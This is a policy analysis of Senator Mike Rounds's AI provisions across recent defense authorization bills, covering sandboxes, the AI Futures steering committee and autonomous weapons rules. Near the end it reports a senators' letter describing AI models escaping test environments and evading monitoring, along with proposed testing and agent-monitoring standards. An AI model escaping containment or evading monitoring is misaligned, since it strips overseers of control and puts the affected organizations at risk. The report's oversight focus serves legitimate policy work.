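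Section 1534 of the FY2026 NDAA requires DOD to set up a task force to build AI "sandboxes," isolated computing environments where people can experiment with, train and develop AI without touching live systems. The task force must also write standard requirements for sandboxes across the department. Rounds's office listed the task force among the provisions he supported and described the sandboxes as open to users "of all technical levels."

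DOD had started work on AI sandboxes before Congress told it to. In December 2024 it announced a $100 million set of AI projects that included sandboxes for experimentation and testing, the National Law Review reported. The FY2025 NDAA had also required a program to meet the testing and processing needs of advanced AI at DOD installations, which overlaps with the task force's work. Section 1534 mainly adds coordination. It only partly matches the roadmap. The working group wanted more computing capacity inside DOD, but it mentioned sandboxes when discussing how to test AI for risks, and the task force's job is broader.

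### Source attribution and security paperwork in FY2027

*Rounds Secures National Defense Victories*, from the Office of Senator Mike Rounds, lists his provisions in the committee version of the FY2027 NDAA. One would require AI models used by DOD to provide "source attribution," with the stated purpose of helping stop the spread of foreign propaganda. An analyst who reads in a model's output that a bridge is closed, for example, should be able to see whether the claim came from an American satellite report or from Russian state media.

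A system that searches a set of documents and summarizes them can cite the documents it found. A language model answering from its training often has no particular document to cite, and it can produce a citation that looks right but is wrong. Rounds's office does not explain whether the rule would cover both kinds of answer or what DOD would have to do when a model cannot name a source. The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of the bill does not include the rule among its AI provisions.

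The roadmap has no close equivalent. It supports labels that show where digital content came from, but mainly for media that the public sees. The four senators got a more similar proposal into the FY2024 NDAA, a study of whether people could trace how AI decision tools reached their answers.

The other provision concerns the Risk Management Framework, the process DOD uses to decide whether software is secure enough for its networks. Rounds wants DOD's chief information officer to cut the paperwork so that AI, cyber and software companies can work with the military more easily. A company can currently face different requirements from different services. According to the committee's summary, the provision calls for one set of policy guidance for all the services, consistent rules for carrying it out, and a modern platform that reads security data automatically and monitors systems in real time.

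The working group supported faster government buying of AI and other software that meets testing standards. The FY2027 provision partly matches that proposal, although it covers software in general and concerns security approval more than purchasing. It also builds on Section 1521 of the FY2026 NDAA, which set mandatory deadlines for officials who approve cloud software. The effect of faster approval will depend on which checks DOD drops. Fewer checks carry some risk, but automatic monitoring could catch problems that a review of documents would miss.

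Rounds's list omits some of the committee's biggest plans for using AI. The committee version would have DOD build a department-wide system for deploying AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and write security standards for them. It also calls for a strategy for private data centers on military bases. Rounds welcomed the bill's "ongoing efforts to accelerate AI adoption" in general terms. As subcommittee chairman, he may have worked on these provisions without listing them.

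The FY2027 NDAA does not appear to have become law by December 5, 2026. The House passed its version, H.R. 8800, on July 22 (Speaker of the House Mike Johnson, *House Republicans Are Rebuilding the Arsenal of Freedom*, 2026). The vote was 216 to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still referred to the NDAA by its Senate bill number, S. 4784, which suggests that the two chambers had not yet agreed on a final text.

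A December release of the final text would not be unusual, since negotiators released the FY2025 text on December 7, 2024, and the FY2026 text on December 8, 2025. The close House vote on the FY2027 bill is also not a strong sign that it will fail, because the House passed its FY2025 bill by only 217 to 199 and the final version still became law. GovWin found that nearly all of the AI provisions in the FY2026 drafts survived negotiations, so the FY2027 provisions probably have a good chance too, but negotiators could still weaken or drop either of Rounds's.

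### Talent and security clearances

The roadmap's workforce recommendations fared less well, at least in the NDAA. The closest match is Section 221 of the FY2025 NDAA, which required DOD to appoint a civilian official by April 30, 2025, to take charge of policy and planning for its AI workforce, according to ETO AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 221*. The official must define who belongs to that workforce and clarify what its members do. The working group had asked DOD to develop career paths in "digital engineering, specifically in AI," and the new official's title, Chief Digital Engineering Recruitment and Management Officer, also refers to digital engineering. Section 222 adds AI courses for members of DOD.

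Section 221 was already in the Senate committee version, so Rounds voted on it, but neither section is on his lists. His own personnel provisions are about cyber. For FY2025 he claimed an update to the training of cyber operators, and for FY2026 more flexible pay for DOD's civilian cyber staff and an agreement making it easier for them to move between parts of the civil service. Some of these people will work on AI, but the provisions don't create an AI career path.

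No provision in the three bills clearly helps the military bring in experienced AI specialists at senior levels, as the roadmap also recommended.

No provision speeds up security clearances for AI specialists either. The closest one, which Rounds promoted in FY2026 as a win for South Dakota, has DOD look for ways to set up secure rooms for classified work with universities, companies and local communities. A university could use such a room for classified AI research, but its researchers would still have to wait for their clearances. The lack of a clearance provision is weak evidence that Congress ignored the roadmap's recommendation, which asked only for continued oversight. Committees can do that through hearings and letters without changing the law.

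### What Rounds's counts and labels mean

For the FY2025 NDAA, Rounds's office divided its list into "Rounds-led" and "Rounds-supported" provisions. The distinction is useful because "supported" can mean very little. That category includes a 4.5 percent pay raise for all troops, which nearly everyone who voted for the bill also supported. "Led" suggests that Rounds proposed the provision or pushed for it. His separate bill on the AI pilot supports that claim, but for most of the other "Rounds-led" provisions the only evidence is his office's claim.

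For FY2026 and FY2027, Rounds' office replaced "Rounds-led" with vaguer headings such as "Rounds' Major National Defense Victories." It also invited readers to see "a full list of his provisions," though the list includes some he only supported. The FY2027 release appears to list the same rules on autonomous weapons under two headings.

A provision missing from the lists published by Rounds's office may still have become law. The office included the FY2026 logistics provision among those he supported in the committee version but left it out of the release on the final bill, although Congress had enacted it as Section 347.

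Rounds's totals are harder to use than his labels. His office wrote that he "authored" 40 provisions in the FY2025 NDAA and 33 in the FY2024 one, but it did not define "authored" or list all 40. The FY2025 release has only 22 entries marked as led, including separate entries for the two parts of Section 237.

The totals suggest that Rounds is a busy member of the committee who gets many of his requests into law. But they cannot show that his influence on AI grew between the two years, because they cover every subject and count each provision equally. Only three of the 22 entries for provisions he led mention AI. The others include support for small-town air shows and $500,000 for cyber cooperation with Jordan.

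## What happened to the proposals on artificial general intelligence and autonomous weapons?

The roadmap asked Senate committees to define AGI and assess its risks, and to consider writing DOD's policy on autonomous weapon systems into law. Congress acted on AGI in the FY2026 NDAA, but rules on autonomous weapons are still in draft as part of the FY2027 NDAA.

### From "AGI" to "AI Futures"

In summer 2025 the Office of Senator Mike Rounds listed an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee among his provisions in the committee version of the FY2026 defense bill. This group of senior DOD officials would study where AI was heading and plan how the department should adopt it. On July 31, after the Armed Services Committee had approved its bill, Rounds introduced a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), to create a body with the same name. It had no cosponsors. The body's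 chairs and main tasks also match his office's description of the earlier provision, so the two texts are probably close.

DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported in December that House and Senate negotiators had renamed the body. The table compares Rounds's bill with the final law, which AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces.

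| | Rounds's bill | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Co-chairs | Deputy secretary of defense and vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Same |
| Deadline to set it up | April 1, 2026 | Same |
| Main task | A strategy for adopting AGI | A policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI "more advanced than any existing" systems and reducing its risks, plus a strategy for adoption |
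| Human control | "Ethical and policy guardrails" | Guardrails to keep appropriate human decision-making "to the extent practical," and an assessment of people's ability to override AI |
| Funding | Resources needed, including through loans and purchase commitments | "Broad resource requirements" |
| Definition of AGI | Yes | None |
| Meetings | No minimum | At least every three months |
| Report to Congress | January 31, 2027, with the unclassified part public | Same |
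| End date | December 31, 2027 | Same |

Rounds has a strong claim to credit for this provision. The steering committee has nearly the same members in both texts, including the second-ranking officers of the military services and the head of the CDAO. Both texts also require the committee to study the same technologies, from AI agents to chips modeled on the brain, and to track adversaries' progress toward AGI.

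The main change is in the purpose. In his bill, Rounds assumed that DOD would adopt AGI and called for a plan. The final law also requires a policy on how to evaluate and govern such systems, and a study of how they would affect commanders. The House Armed Services Committee's summary of the law, *Fostering Innovation & Technology*, mentions the policy but not the steering committee. This may mean that House negotiators cared more about the policy, though it doesn't show who wrote that requirement.

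The final law uses the term AGI four times without defining it, although the working group's first request was for a better definition. Rounds's bill defined AGI as AI systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks," which was loose enough that people could argue some existing models already qualified. The final law avoids this argument by covering anything beyond existing systems, but it does not specify a date for "existing." If the word refers to December 2025, when the law passed, the policy should cover many models that companies have released since. If it refers to whatever exists when the policy is applied, a system would fall outside the policy as soon as someone built it.

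Congress also assigned the analysis to DOD, although the roadmap had asked Senate committees to do it with the help of experts. This was a sensible choice for military questions, because DOD has classified intelligence that outside experts lack. But the steering committee is not required to estimate how dangerous AGI would be for the country as a whole.

### Has DOD set up the steering committee?

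There is no public sign that DOD has set up the steering committee. Basumallik and colleagues found none as of June 30, 2026, three months after the deadline, and none seems to have appeared since. DOD may have met the deadline without saying so, because the law does not require it to announce the committee or its meetings.

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in March about the steering committee's importance for competition with China (Office of Senator Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). He wanted a briefing for Senate staff within 60 days.

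Basumallik and colleagues think the steering committee could push DOD to prepare for AGI but could also fail. It has no staff or budget of its own and might meet only three or four times before its report is due. Its members are among the busiest people in the department and may send subordinates in their place. DOD has had trouble staffing related work. In *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, Oliverio (2026) reports that DOD's office for the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten positions by February 2026.

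The report due on January 31 should be the first public evidence of what the steering committee has done. After that, the committee has 11 months left and isn't required to deliver anything else.

A House amendment filed in June 2026 would create a more permanent arrangement by adding an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" to the CDAO's work (House Rules Committee, 2026). Many filed amendments never get a vote, so the filing shows only that some members are interested.

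### DOD's policy on autonomous weapons

DOD issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It does not require a person to approve each shot, so a commander could study an area, decide that the only vehicles in it are enemy tanks, and launch a weapon that picks its own targets.

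Senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and again before anyone uses it in operations. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews for an "urgent military need."

The directive is not a law, so DOD can change it without asking Congress. Legislators have responded by requiring more information, as Basumallik and colleagues describe. The FY2024 NDAA requires DOD to brief the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The FY2025 law requires yearly reports through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons DOD has approved and deployed. Section 1061 of the FY2026 law requires DOD to tell the committees about each waiver within 30 days and explain it.

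The yearly reports closely match the roadmap's suggestion that DOD tell Congress when it develops or deploys autonomous weapons. Rounds's list for the FY2026 committee version does not include the notices about waivers.

Whether to write the policy into law became a more pressing question in 2026. On January 9, Hegseth told DOD to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. In his strategy memo from the same day, he argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The AI company Anthropic then refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and DOD retaliated (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

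On June 5 President Trump gave DOD 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. That deadline passed in early September, and DOD does not seem to have published a new version.

### What the FY2027 committee version would require

The Armed Services Committee finished work on its bill days after Trump's order. The bill would write the directive's review process into law, keep its standard of "appropriate levels" of human judgment, and spell out more of what that standard involves. According to Liang, operators would have to be able to supervise a system, step in or shut it down, and take manual control if something fails. The system would have to give them enough data to monitor it, and keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets.

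The bill would also require DOD's operational test office to ensure that the systems work as expected in realistic conditions, against enemies who adapt. The administration's budget request for the year would cut that office by two-thirds, so it might not have enough people to do this well.

A separate rule would ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon." The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes a statement already in the FY2025 NDAA that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. A ban would be much firmer than a statement of policy, but it would not stop DOD from using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons. A bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would prohibit that use.

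DOD would also have to keep a central record of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. This could be one of the more useful parts of the bill, because units could learn from each other's near misses before anyone dies, but the record depends on people reporting their own mistakes.

Liang notes that the committee still largely endorses DOD's embrace of autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

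The House bill would give DOD a year to update its policy and would require procedures for identifying who authorizes, supervises and ends the use of force. It is less detailed than the Senate bill and leaves more decisions to DOD.

### Who wrote the rules?

Rounds's office lists the rules twice, once among his own "victories" and once among the provisions he supported. The first entry describes "artificial intelligence governance rules" to make sure that autonomous weapons and AI tools "require human judgment when appropriate." The second describes a provision that writes DOD's review process into law, with standards for human judgment, testing, prohibited uses and incident reports. The second entry matches the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary nearly word for word.

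Liang traces most of the language to Democrats. Jack Reed, the top Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, and Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the defense appropriations subcommittee, introduced a bill on June 8, two days before the committee finished. The Republican majority accepted the bill's language into the base text, the draft the committee works from. The draft also included substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona and Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia.

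O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, credit Kelly alone and describe the provision as an amendment. Their account is consistent with Liang's if the committee combined Kelly's text with the Coons-Reed bill, but this is hard to check because the committee made its amendments in private. Kelly then voted against the whole NDAA over its $1.15 trillion cost and the war with Iran, but the committee approved it 18 to 9.

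The available evidence suggests that Reed, Coons and Kelly wrote most of the provision, though Rounds's office does not mention any of them. Rounds could still have had a real part in it. The committee's summary lists the provision under cybersecurity, data and AI, which is close to the work of the subcommittee he chairs. Republicans had the majority, so as chairman he could have tried to keep the text out of the draft if he disliked it. He may also have negotiated its wording, or written a separate section that his office counts as the "governance rules."

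### Are the rules too weak?

Critics who want stricter rules object most to the word "appropriate." Under that wording, a commander's decision to launch a weapon could count as enough human judgment for everything the weapon does afterwards. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, three signatories argued that a person should approve each target "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment," instead of "rubber-stamping" a machine's suggestions.

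The same group welcomed the Senate draft as stronger than the House's. It cited a poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation that found 75 percent of Americans want meaningful human judgment in decisions about lethal force. The poll compared this with leaving such decisions entirely to AI, so it did not measure whether the public wants a person to approve each target.

Some Democrats proposed stricter bills. Gizmodo reported that Senator Adam Schiff's bill would give a human commander the final say on any action by an autonomous weapon and protect whistleblowers. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would prohibit three military uses of AI, including nuclear launches, because, according to her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), some decisions are "too risky and too consequential for machines to decide."

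Basumallik and colleagues note that the committee version does not address the directive's waivers, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still skip the review in an urgent case.

Another objection, made by O'Shaughnessy and Oyer in Just Security, is that autonomous weapons are only one of the ways military AI can harm civilians. They give the example of a missile that hit a school during the war with Iran and killed 175 people, mostly girls. The technology scholar Kevin Baker blamed outdated information in Maven, DOD's targeting software. The school had once been part of a military compound but no longer was by 2016. If Baker is right, requiring a person to approve the target might not have helped, because that person could have been looking at the same outdated information.

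The proposed rules may partly address this. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, thinks they would bring some governance to AI that helps plan strikes. Records of how a system chose a target could also help investigators find bad data, though only after the strike.

### Rounds's case for speed

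Rounds's office describes the rules as requiring human judgment "without slowing down our warfighters and industry partners." It doesn't elaborate, but the concern about delay is serious. A ship under attack by dozens of drones may have only seconds to respond, and a crew that must approve every shot could lose the ship. Strict rules could also discourage small companies, which can't easily pay for long reviews, from working on these weapons.

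This is a good argument against requiring a person to approve every target. It is much weaker against the committee version, which has no such requirement and mostly puts into law a review that DOD already carries out. The new testing and record-keeping would take some time and money, but they would give commanders better reasons to trust the weapons.

The bigger drawback may be that laws are harder to change than directives. Basumallik and colleagues suggest letting the rules expire after one or two years, which would force Congress to revisit them. That would help if the rules proved too rigid, but the protections would lapse if Congress failed to renew them.

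### The letter with Maria Cantwell

Rounds went further on AI safety in a letter he and Cantwell sent on October 13, 2026, to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and to Jay Clayton, who heads national intelligence and also leads a White House group called the Task Force for Super Intelligence. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the federal government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence." The task force's name therefore does not mean that it deals only with AI beyond human ability.

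The senators were responding to AI models that had broken out of test environments and into real organizations' systems. Companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" of models escaping, evading monitoring or otherwise behaving unexpectedly, they wrote in the letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* quotes. They asked for three things:

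- Standards for the safety and security of advanced AI, including the places where companies train and test it. The Commerce Department's AI testing center, CAISSI, would lead this work with more money and staff.
- Independent tests by CAISSI, the Department of Energy and the national laboratories for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological threats and escapes from test environments. Universities and qualified companies would test models too.
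- More use of AI to defend computer systems, with help from agencies such as the National Security Agency and DARPA.

Johnson (2026) explains in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* that government testing of AI models is currently voluntary, and that companies largely choose who else may test their unreleased models. Johnson writes that the senators want new regulations, but it is less clear whether they would force companies to submit their models for testing.

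A second letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) published on November 17, focuses on cyber defense. Rounds and Cantwell proposed a national challenge to shorten the time between finding a serious software flaw and protecting people from it. They also asked for security standards for the AI agents that do this work, with continuous monitoring, audits and limits on what the agents can access.

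Much of this is consistent with Rounds's support for AI in cyber defense in April 2023. At that time he worried mainly about rivals and attackers, and he did not commit to any particular regulation. He now pays more attention to what the models themselves might do, and he has put his name to federal standards and independent testing, partly because models have misbehaved without an attacker telling them to. Cantwell signed too, so some of the wording may be hers.

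However, Rounds has not endorsed the pause he opposed in 2023. Neither letter appears to contain a request for developers to slow down, and in November the senators wanted organizations to be able to use more powerful defensive AI "quickly and safely."
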